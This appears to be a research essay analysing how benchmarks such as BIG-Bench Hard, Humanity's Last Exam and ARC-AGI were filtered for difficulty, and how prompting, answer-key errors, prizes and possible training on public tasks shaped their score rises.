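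It isn't clear why the prompts worked. Schaeffer and colleagues tested Codex with worked examples in which the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were still right. Averaged over the benchmark, Codex did almost as well as with valid reasoning, and better than with answers alone. The researchers also found mistakes in the original prompts for at least three tasks. So the examples can't have helped mainly by teaching Codex correct methods. Perhaps the examples just got Codex to write out intermediate steps, which it could already do, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

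In the answer-only results, PaLM beat the average rater on six tasks, although Schaeffer and colleagues name it among the models that had previously fallen short on them. Suzgun and colleagues put instructions and answer options in the prompt and had the model write out its answer. This changed set-up may explain some of the six results, and luck may explain others. Most tasks have 250 questions, so a model's score on a task can easily move three points by chance, enough to lift it past a human average it had narrowly missed.

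### From 74% to saturation

Better elicitation kept raising scores after the release. In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2023) had models write their reasoning as a program. An ordinary interpreter ran the lines it could, and the language model guessed the results of the rest, such as a line that checks whether a sentence is sarcastic. This method scored 84% with a later version of InstructGPT, 12 points more than step-by-step prompting of the same model, and 91% with GPT-4.

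The earlier InstructGPT scored 51.8% with answer-only prompts, and the later one scored 84% with Chain of Code, 32 points higher. Step-by-step prompting had added about 17 points to the earlier model's score, and Chain of Code added another 12 to the later model's. That leaves roughly 3 or 4 points for improvement in the model itself. This split would change if the later model gained more from step-by-step prompting than the earlier one did, but better elicitation clearly accounts for most of the gain.

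Some of the 84% score also came from a code interpreter outside the model. A long sum with brackets is hard for a language model to do in one go but easy for a program, so the score measures what the model and the interpreter can do together.

According to the wiki, several frontier models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard with common prompts by 2024. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which had used the benchmark as one of its six tests, stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Kearns writes that the leaderboard's creators considered it obsolete because the six tests did not assess newer reasoning and agentic abilities. According to *SUPERNOVA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, most modern language models have saturated BIG-Bench Hard.

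Scores from different sources are hard to combine into one curve. The leaderboard, for example, took the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the models never wrote out their reasoning. A chart that mixed these results with chain-of-thought results could show a large rise or fall where only the testing method had changed.

The benchmark's release may have raised scores in this later period. Developers often reported BIG-Bench Hard scores at model launches, so they had a reason to care about them, and the questions and answers were public, so some models may have memorised them. But the pace can be explained without either effect. At Ho and colleagues' growth rate before April 2024 (0.352 units a year), a benchmark with a slope of 4 would go from 74% to 90% in about ten months, and one with a slope of 2 in about twenty. GPT-4 with Chain of Code passed 90% within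 about fifteen months.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

In 2025 a team at Google DeepMind released a successor, BIG-Bench Extra Hard. It replaces each of the 23 tasks with a much harder one that tests a similar skill. The new tasks have longer inputs, need more steps and allow fewer shortcuts.

The builders set the difficulty by running each draft task on two Google models, the general-purpose Gemini 1.5 Flash and the reasoning model Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. If either did too well, they made the task harder or replaced it, until both scored below 70%.

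The builders selected tasks directly for difficulty, but they judged each task by the average score over many questions, so bad luck played little part. The reference models' particular weaknesses could still have shaped the tasks, and the top score at launch did come from OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not a reference model.

The launch scores are reported in two ways. By ordinary accuracy, the best general-purpose model got 23.9% and the best reasoning model got 54.2%. By the harmonic mean of the task scores, they got 9.8% and 44.8%. The harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores. For example, a model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%. Using the harmonic mean therefore made the benchmark look harder, although the models' answers were the same.

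The harmonic mean also makes later progress on BIG-Bench Extra Hard easy to misread. Google's description of Gemma 4 on Hugging Face gives a score of 74.4% for the 31-billion-parameter version of this family of models, whose downloadable weights were released in April 2026. That score is probably ordinary accuracy, because the same table lists the older Gemma 3 27B at 19.3%, while that model's harmonic mean at the benchmark's launch was 4.9%. The 74.4% should therefore be compared with 54.2%, the best ordinary accuracy at launch, which gives a rise of 20 points in a little over a year. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* lists the 74.4% alongside harmonic means, which makes the rise look like 30 points.

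Gemma 4 scored 55 points higher than Gemma 3, a model of about the same size. But Google tested Gemma 3 without extended reasoning, while Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* labels the new models as "thinking" versions. The 55-point gain therefore reflects both a better model and more computing time per answer.

The 74.4% score is best treated as a minimum for the frontier of late 2026. LLM Stats lists only nine models, and the third-place model scores just 33.1%, so the leading closed models are evidently missing. Those models are generally stronger than a 31-billion-parameter model from April and may have come close to saturating the benchmark, but that is a guess. Some papers still repeat older impressions of its difficulty. *SUPERNOVA* puts strong reasoning models at about 50%, and *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), from September,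 still describes the best scores as modest.

### Removing easy questions from old benchmarks

Builders can also make an old benchmark harder by removing questions. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024), Gupta, Ross and colleagues did this to three multiple-choice tests: ARC (science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI), MMLU (57 subjects) and CommonsenseQA.

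Their filter used seven leading open models. It removed 90% of the easy questions, defined as those that all seven models answered correctly with more than 80% confidence. It also removed questions that all seven could confidently answer from the options alone, and some questions from groups of near-duplicates. The table shows the effect on Qwen2-72B, the top scorer and one of the seven, and on Llama 3 8B, a small model outside the seven.

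| Benchmark | Questions removed | Qwen2-72B, before and after | Llama 3 8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 68.9% | 93.9% → 83.0% | 88.3% → 72.1% |
| MMLU | 43.0% | 84.1% → 74.3% | 66.4% → 50.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.3% | 88.5% → 84.5% | 76.5% → 68.0% |

The models were the same, and their order hardly changed. Across 29 models, the rank correlation between the old and new versions was at least 0.95 on all three tests. Phang and colleagues found a different result when they filtered with one model at a time, partly because of how the two methods choose questions. Here, an easy question is one that all seven models got right, so removing it takes one correct answer from each of them and cannot change their order.

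Gupta and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the three benchmarks are not yet saturated and that models have room to improve. This fits the error rates but not the number of questions missed. Qwen2-72B missed about 215 of the 3,530 questions in ARC and about 186 of the 1,097 in the filtered version, so its error rate nearly tripled even though it had fewer questions left to learn. Some of the remaining errors may come from wrong answer keys, which the researchers also tried and failed to remove.

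The filtered ARC also does not clearly distinguish the top models any better. Qwen2-72B's lead over Llama 3.1 70B grew from 0.5 points to 1.1, but so few questions are left that chance alone can move a score by about a point.

### When a failed subset is a fair test

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that they don't need questions that every model gets right, because those questions cost money to run and do little to distinguish models. On this view, the questions that models fail are a legitimate measure of the difficulty that remains.

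Selecting tasks that models have failed is appropriate for some purposes. A developer deciding what to work on next should look at failures. Someone choosing between two new models can compare them on a failed subset, provided that neither model was used to filter the tasks and both get the same prompts and tools. Gupta and colleagues' version of ARC ranks models in much the same order as the full version, at less than a third of the cost.

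The defence is weaker when people use the subset as evidence of what models cannot do. A model's failure on a task is always a failure with a particular prompt, and changing the prompt raised the number of BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which Codex beat the average human rater from 5 to 17. The subset may also omit some tasks that models still fail, since BIG-Bench Hard's builders dropped 13 unsolved tasks.

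Comparisons with people also need care. A task passed the main cut only if the average rater did at least as well as the best model, so tasks on which the raters happened to do unusually well were more likely to be included. The raters' scores were already uncertain. According to the wiki, raters worked for limited periods, some tasks changed during the rating, and some raters could look things up online.

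A set of tasks chosen because models failed them is least suited to judging how fast models are improving. Before any tasks were removed based on model scores, there were 78, and earlier models had beaten the average rater on 42 of them (54%). With step-by-step prompting, Codex beat the average rater on 17 more, which brought the total to at least 59 (76%), a gain of 22 percentage points. On the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the same 17 successes raise the share from zero to 74%.

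## How Humanity's Last Exam was filtered and how its scores rose

For Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), released in January 2025, the organisers offered experts prizes for new questions that the best models of the day got wrong. BIG-Bench Hard instead reused tasks that models had failed in an existing collection. HLE has 2,500 questions with short, checkable answers, on subjects from mathematics to the humanities. At launch, OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, and by autumn 2026 the top score was about 55%.

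### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The Center for AI Safety ran the project with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Leading models were already scoring above 90% on MMLU, so the organisers wanted a much harder benchmark. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the prize pool was $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper if the organisers accepted one of their questions. Nearly 1,000 people contributed.

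Before anyone could submit a question to *Humanity's Last Exam*, the system tried it on several frontier models (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Questions with images went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions went to those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview. If a question asked for an exact answer, such as a number or a name, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple choice, one model was allowed to get it right.

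The looser rule for multiple choice allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess at random on a question with five options, the chance that all six are wrong is 0.8⁶, or 26%, so the strict rule would reject most such questions even though no model can solve them. The chance that at most one model guesses right is 66%, so the looser rule would keep most of them.

| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Attempts tested on the models | over 70,000 |
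| Passed the models and went to human reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Public questions after expert review | 2,700 |
| Final public set | 2,500 |

The models therefore eliminated about four in five attempts, though some attempts may have been reworked versions of the same question. Reviewers, who all had graduate degrees, then scored the questions against a rubric and suggested improvements. The organisers and reviewers approved the best questions in a second round. But reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

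After the release, the organisers paid the public to find mistakes. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those that were easy to look up. They replaced some of the lost questions from a reserve. Scale Labs reports that models scored about the same on the final set as on the earlier one.

### The launch scores

Phan and colleagues ran the models again on the finished questions, so the filtering models' scores come from this new run, not from the failures recorded during filtering. The table gives results for the final 2,500 questions, but the last two models could not read images and answered only the text questions.

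| Model | Used in the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text only) |
| o3-mini, high effort | No | 13.4% (text only) |

Phan and colleagues write that the low accuracy is "partially by design", because they had tried to remove questions that existing models could answer. They attribute the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers. They could have run the models repeatedly and discarded more questions, but chose not to. They warn that small changes in accuracy near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

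About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice. With five options per question, a model that guessed on all of them and got every other question wrong would score about 5%, higher than four of the eight models scored. A rise from 3% to 5% could therefore come entirely from more guessing or from chance, which is why the warning is needed.

Filtering does not seem to have lowered the scores of the models used in the filter much relative to other models. Grok 2, which was not used in the filter, still scored only 3.0%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model like o1, scored within a point of o1. This is very different from round 1 of Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa scored 47.6% on items chosen because BERT got them wrong. Models from three developers usually all had to get a question wrong for it to pass HLE's filter, so few questions can have passed because of one model's peculiarities.

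The exception may be o3-mini, which scored 5 points higher than either o1 or DeepSeek-R1. It may have been better at the subjects HLE covers, or it may have scored higher because it wasn't one of the models used to filter the questions. Its version date is 31 January 2025, about a week after HLE's release, so the release is very unlikely to have improved the model.

HLE also records how confident models are in their answers. At launch they were usually far too confident, which Scale Labs takes as strong evidence that they make things up. The filter weakens this evidence. Suppose a model is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 of them right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but on a benchmark containing only the 100 questions it got wrong, it would still be 90% sure of each answer and score zero.

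### Scores from 2025 to 2026

The next table shows the best reported scores over time. The April figure comes from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). The February figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's dashboard, as quoted in a forecasting question, Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026). The May 2026 figure comes from Scale AI's results, as listed in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*, and the last figure comes from Scale Labs' current leaderboard.

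| Date | Best score | Model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 8.0% | o1 | All |
| April 2025 | 18.6% | – | Text only |
| February 2026 | 38.3% | Gemini 3 Pro | All |
| May 2026 | 46.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | All |
| Autumn 2026 | 54.8% | – | All |

In between, around June 2025, all reported scores were still below 30%, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Separate runs in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* agree well with the latest figure, with scores of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. Newer models have come out since, so the best available model may now score higher.

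Scale Labs asks each model for an answer and a confidence estimate, and does not mention giving it web search or other tools. Results from systems that can search the web should be plotted on a separate curve, because a search engine might find the answer to an obscure factual question without the model knowing any more about the subject. The organisers' search filter will have removed only the questions of this kind that were easiest to look up.

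Newer versions of HLE also need separate curves. The organisers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a copy that they keep correcting. They have also replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones, and so selected for difficulty again. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked new models on a set called HLE-Diamond, where Claude Fable 5.2 came ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Adding results from either set to the table could create a rise or fall unrelated to the models.

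The top score on the original questions rose by 47 points in about 20 months, or roughly 2.3 points a month. That is fast, but slower than the organisers thought possible. Phan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of the year, because scores on earlier benchmarks had quickly gone from near zero to near perfect. In February 2026, the best score on the dashboard was still 12 points below 50%.

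### GPQA as a comparison

GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions, is a useful comparison because its builders screened the questions by testing them on people. For GPQA Diamond, its hardest part, they kept questions that experts in the subject answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access. The questions were also hard for the models of the time, but the builders did not discard a question because a model had solved it.

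According to OpenAI, o1 was already answering about three-quarters of GPQA Diamond questions correctly when HLE came out. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index of model intelligence because models had saturated it. The best GPQA Diamond score could therefore have risen by at most about 25 points over roughly the period in which the best HLE score rose by 47.

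Much of this contrast comes from where the scores started. In the logistic model from earlier, the relevant quantity is the change in the logit of the score. Going from 8% to 55% on HLE is a change of 2.6 logits. If saturation means a score of about 95%, going from 75% to saturation on GPQA Diamond is a change of 1.8. So the rise on HLE is more than twice the rise on GPQA Diamond in percentage points, but less than one and a half times as large in logits.

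The remaining difference may exist because HLE has a steeper slope, or because its release led developers to work on the kinds of question it contains. The GPQA figure may also be too low, because a model that has reached the ceiling cannot show further improvement. GPQA is not free of release effects either, since it came out earlier and developers had been reporting scores on it for years.

### Wrong answers in the key

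In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used AI tools and human reviewers to check HLE's chemistry and biology questions against the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

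The organisers had done their own audits, asking students from leading American universities to fully solve samples of 200 questions. After a first audit, they removed or revised questions with similar faults and drew a new sample. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. In response to FutureHouse, they arranged a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found disagreement on about 18%. Phan and colleagues argue that such rates are in line with other well-known benchmarks and that experts disagree more often in fields like medicine. The organisers later launched HLE-Rolling to keep correcting the questions.

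The most thorough audit so far is *HLE-Verified* (2026), by Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each of the 2,500 questions, several frontier models tried each one eight times, and Alibaba's experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain, often because the question depended on an unstated assumption or needed a specialist they did not have.

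Many corrections were to the worked explanation that accompanies an answer, which does not affect scores, so the usable questions were not limited to the 668. To measure the effect on scores, Zhai and colleagues looked separately at questions where they had changed the question itself or its official answer. The table shows results for text-only questions, averaged over five runs.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Flawed questions, original | Flawed questions, corrected |
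|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Correcting the test raised all four models' overall scores by 8 to 10 points. Since launch, the top score has taken three or four months, on average, to rise that much.

The table also allows an estimate of how common the flaws were. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the flawed questions and 10 points overall. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, about 26% of all questions were flawed. The same calculation for the other three models gives the same figure.

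### How the filter collected them

Filtering for questions that models got wrong helps explain why a test written by experts has so many wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues give an example about speculative decoding, a technique in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked how often the draft is accepted if both models are the same. The correct acceptance rate is exactly 1, but the official answer was that it is below 1, because graphics cards make tiny rounding errors that differ between the two steps. A model that gave the textbook answer of 1 would have failed, so the filter would have kept the question.

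HLE's counts show roughly how much the filter could raise the share of such errors. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and nearly all of these passed the filter. That is 2,100 questions, or 16% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers. At 5%, the share would be 27%. So a fairly low error rate among contributors could produce rates as high as those the audits found, unless reviewers caught the mistakes. Reviewers didn't have to spend more than five minutes checking a solution, so they would have missed many.

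If this is what happened, many of the flawed questions should be fairly easy once corrected, because the filter would have removed any easy question whose answer was marked correctly. The *HLE-Verified* results fit this. The table's figures imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions that did not need correcting and 52% on the corrected ones. For Grok 4.1, the scores are 24% and 43%. The gap is smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, at 46% and 50%, and only one percentage point for Gemini 3 Pro.

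The gap may have other causes. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as one source of evidence for their corrections, which may have made the new official answers more like the ones models tend to give. The questions that did not need correcting also include uncertain ones, some of which may be wrong too. The models' confidence supports the same conclusion as their scores, though. GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the flawed questions after correction. It had often been confident of answers that were wrong according to the original key.

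### The ceiling

Wrong official answers matter most when scores are high. On the original flawed questions, the models in the table scored at most 20%. If a perfect model also matched the official answer on 20% of them and got everything else right, it would score about 79%. The uncertain questions could lower that ceiling further. The organisers' figure of 15.4% disagreement implies a higher ceiling of about 85%, though experts may disagree with an answer that is right.

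While scores are still low, the same errors mainly make models look worse than they are. Near the ceiling, progress could appear to stall because models had already answered all the correctly marked questions. Scale Labs expects this and describes HLE-Rolling as a replacement for when frontier models "begin to hit the noise ceiling" of the original.

A model that scored well above the ceiling would probably have been trained on the answers, because it would have to give the same wrong answers as the key.

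### What the release could have added

At Ho and colleagues' growth rate since April 2024 (0.689 units a year), the frontier gained about 1.15 units in the 20 months after HLE's release. Even if a benchmark's release had no effect on progress, that gain would have raised scores from 8% to 44% on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope of about 1.9, and to 90% on one with a slope of 4. HLE scores reached 55%, which corresponds to a slope of 2.3.

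The general improvement in AI is enough to explain the 47-point rise if HLE's slope is at least 2.3, which is not unusually steep. If the slope is 1.9, then 11 of those points need another explanation, such as a release effect or faster growth in 2026. A fairly shallow slope would be plausible for a test that covers dozens of subjects, but we can't determine the slope from HLE's own curve, because a release effect may have made it steeper.

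Scores had so much room to rise because of the filter. Suppose the final questions are typical of the 13,000 that passed the filter, and that o1 and today's best model can both solve every question it removed. Across all 70,000 attempts, o1 would have scored about 83% and today's best model about 92%, a rise of 9 points instead of the 47 on the final questions. The rise would be larger if o1 failed many of the removed questions, which is likely because an exact-answer question was removed if any one of up to six models got it right.

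Developers had reasons to care about HLE. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* notes that both OpenAI and Google had included it in reports on their models by June 2025. They may have bought more expert-written training questions as a result, or given more weight to obscure academic knowledge, but we can't tell from the published scores whether they did.

The organisers could settle part of the question with a private set of questions, similar in quality and difficulty to the public ones, which they kept back to detect models that do better on the public questions because they have seen them. Much higher scores on the public set would mean that publication had raised scores without improving the ability HLE is meant to measure. Scale Labs has not reported any model's score on the private set.

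## What the three ARC-AGI benchmarks show about low launch scores

Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that models could answer. The ARC-AGI benchmarks were built mainly by testing tasks on people and keeping the ones they could solve. Language models still scored close to zero on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks at first, but the time they took to solve each one varied widely.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. He defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so he wanted tasks that nobody could prepare for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 a year later.

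### Testing tasks on people

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, such as every object falling to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two people who tried the 100 private tasks used for official scores got 97% and 98%.

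Simple programs could solve many of those tasks. In the first public competition, in 2020, the best single entry solved 20% of the private tasks. All the entries together solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search, which tries huge numbers of short programs until one fits the examples.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complicated rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARC-AGI-2* how they avoided tasks that brute-force search could solve and included types of rule that AI systems had struggled with. Past machine failures therefore influenced the kinds of task, which is the mild form of difficulty selection. The builders chose individual tasks by testing them on people, keeping a task only if at least two of the 407 participants solved some part of it within two attempts.

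ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player presses keys or clicks on cells, without instructions or a stated goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the builders required that random key presses solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, though they tolerated lucky wins on the easy opening levels. This rule selects games that a machine fails, but a random player is about the weakest machine possible. Early AI entries in a preview competition also informed the design, but the paper gives no rule for dropping a game that a frontier model had solved.

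A typical person can therefore fail some tasks that count as "solvable by humans". On ARC-AGI-2, people succeeded in 66% of their attempts at a test grid. But because of the human checks, few tasks can have wrong answer keys, so models can score close to 100%. In ARC Prize's results table, ten entries from June to November 2026 have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%.

### Similar starts and different waits

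Where the last column has two figures, the first is for ARC Prize's standard setup and the second for a setup adapted to the developer's own software.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2020 | Best competition entry | 20% | – | – |
| End of 2023 | Best competition entry | 33% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| November 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | – | – |
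| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7% | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% / 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% / 100% |

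The early figures come from several ARC-AGI-1 task sets of somewhat different difficulty. The Opus 4.5 score is from ARC Prize's review of 2025. The 70.3% is an ARC Prize figure that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

Language models took four years to get from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, as Chollet noted in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months. On ARC-AGI-3, it rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in just over five months, even without the adapted setup.

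The first scores could not have predicted this, because scores near zero hardly distinguish between systems. On ARC-AGI-1, Icecuber, the brute-force program that won in 2020, scored 17% in a later test, and o3 scored 53%. On ARC-AGI-2, they scored 1.6% and 3.0%, a difference of about two tasks out of 120. Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as mostly noise.

The logistic model from earlier shows that models with similarly low scores can be very different distances from 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 5 and the frontier gains 0.689 units a year. A model that scores 3% is then about a year of progress away from 50%, and one that scores 0.1% is about two years away. On a test with 120 tasks, the second model would usually get 0%, as would a model ten years away.

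### Reasoning models and general progress

ARC-AGI-1 took so long to saturate because making language models bigger did little to raise scores. Developers scaled them up more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the top score rose only from 20% to about 33%, and most of that gain came from better program search.

Scores then rose quickly with systems that adapt to each puzzle while solving it. Some competition teams used test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on the puzzle's own examples before it answers. OpenAI's o3 instead reasoned at length. Its preview version scored 75.7% at about $200 a task, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, language models without such methods still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026. A formula that assumes steady growth would not have predicted the quick rise, because it depended on a different kind of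 system.

By the time ARC-AGI-2 came out, reasoning models existed and were improving fast. With a slope of 5, roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply for ARC-AGI, general progress would have raised the score from 3% to about 84% in 18 months. The actual score reached 92.5% by July 2026, which would take a slope of about 7.5, and 95.8% after the full 18 months, which would take a slope of 6.4. So general progress can explain most of the rise, though perhaps not all of its speed. The fitted slope of 5 may also partly reflect developers' work on ARC.

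ARC-AGI-3 is much harder to explain this way. At the same growth rate and slope, its score would have gone from 0.5% to about 2% by September. Reaching 62.7% would have required a slope of about 19, far steeper than any other in this comparison.

Part of the reason is the scoring rule. A model's score on each level it completes is the square of the ratio of human actions to its own, so a model that takes three times as many actions as people gets a ninth of the credit. Later levels count for more, and a player must finish each level to reach the next. A model that has a 50% chance of completing each level it reaches in a five-level game, and takes three times as many actions as people, would score 1.3% on average. With a 90% chance and the same number of actions as people, it would average 69%.

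ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggests that understanding a game and playing it efficiently tend to improve together. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally needs about as many actions as people do. With the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, whereas ARC Prize had expected models to keep wasting moves even on games they could solve.

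### The same model in two setups

Changing how models are prompted and run has raised scores on all three benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1 when asked directly. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt got 43% by having it write thousands of candidate programs for each task and testing them on that task's examples. On ARC-AGI-2, the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% by having it repeatedly check and revise its solutions, which increased the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task.

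The launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depended on the setup. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% by itself and 97.1% with software from a team at Duke University that helped it manage its history of moves. In another game it scored 0.0% either way. The ARC Prize Foundation concludes that software built around a few known games does not carry over to new ones, so it keeps such results off its official leaderboard. But the first game shows that a model can score zero because of the setup even when it has most of the ability it needs.

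OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a more general change. The standard setup threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material when the conversation got long. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting score of 38.3% with the official 7.8%, a fivefold difference. OpenAI's "tripled" fits better with the 13.3% that Sol had scored on the easier public games, so the new settings probably added about 25 points on those games.

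The public games were almost solved by then. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. This method scored 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% in the official test, which used the harder private games.

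However, elicitation does not explain most of the official rise. Scores on the standard setup rose from 0.5% in March to 62.7% in September, and the adapted setup added another 37 points. The standard setup changed slightly during that time, with a new prompt that invited models to carry notes from one move to the next, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That may have helped, but the July and September scores both came after that change and still differ by 55 points.

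### Prizes and deliberate work on ARC

ARC offers better evidence of a release effect than any other benchmark covered so far, because many people worked on it openly and for prize money. The prize pool grew from $20,000 in 2020 to more than $1 million in 2024, when 1,430 teams took part, and $2 million in 2026. ARC Prize also added prizes partway through the 2026 competition to encourage people to keep trying new ideas on ARC-AGI-3.

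The money seems to have changed what people worked on. Chollet and colleagues knew of at least seven organisations with more than $1 million in funding that were trying to solve ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. Some start-ups had changed their plans to work on it, and several large corporate labs had begun internal efforts. During the five-month contest, the team MindsAI raised its score from 33% to 55.5%.

At that point the best general-purpose model on ARC Prize's list, o1-preview, scored 18% when asked directly. Work aimed at ARC therefore accounted for about 37 points of the top score, though the two systems were tested on different sets of 100 tasks. Of the three benchmarks, the one that took longest to saturate shows the clearest effect from release. But publication alone had led to little progress in the previous four years, so much of the gain probably came from the prize and from the better language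 models that teams could build on.

There is also direct evidence of training on ARC tasks. Chollet said OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1's public training set, which the rules allowed because the set exists to teach the format. Competition teams went much further and generated large numbers of artificial ARC puzzles for training. NVARC, which won in 2025 with 24% on ARC-AGI-2, relied heavily on them.

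For other frontier models, the evidence is less direct. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, conclude that developers' models are now overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, "accidentally or intentionally", but cannot say how much this raises scores. The ARC data in training could have come from the web, but four major labs reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025, so they had a reason to care about the results.

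The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) goes further and says that labs tune their systems to ARC's logic. Its main example is Poetiq, which did build a specialised ARC solver. The article also takes lower scores on hidden tasks as a sign that models had seen the public ones. This is weak evidence in the case of ARC-AGI-1, because its public tasks were easier than the hidden ones.

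Test-time training is the best candidate for an improvement in the ability ARC is meant to measure, and not just in ARC scores. Two of its pioneers, Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, were using it on ARC in 2023, and the 2024 prize made it popular. But reasoning models did the most to raise frontier scores, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper traces one of them, o1, back to research on chain-of-thought prompting, which was not about ARC.

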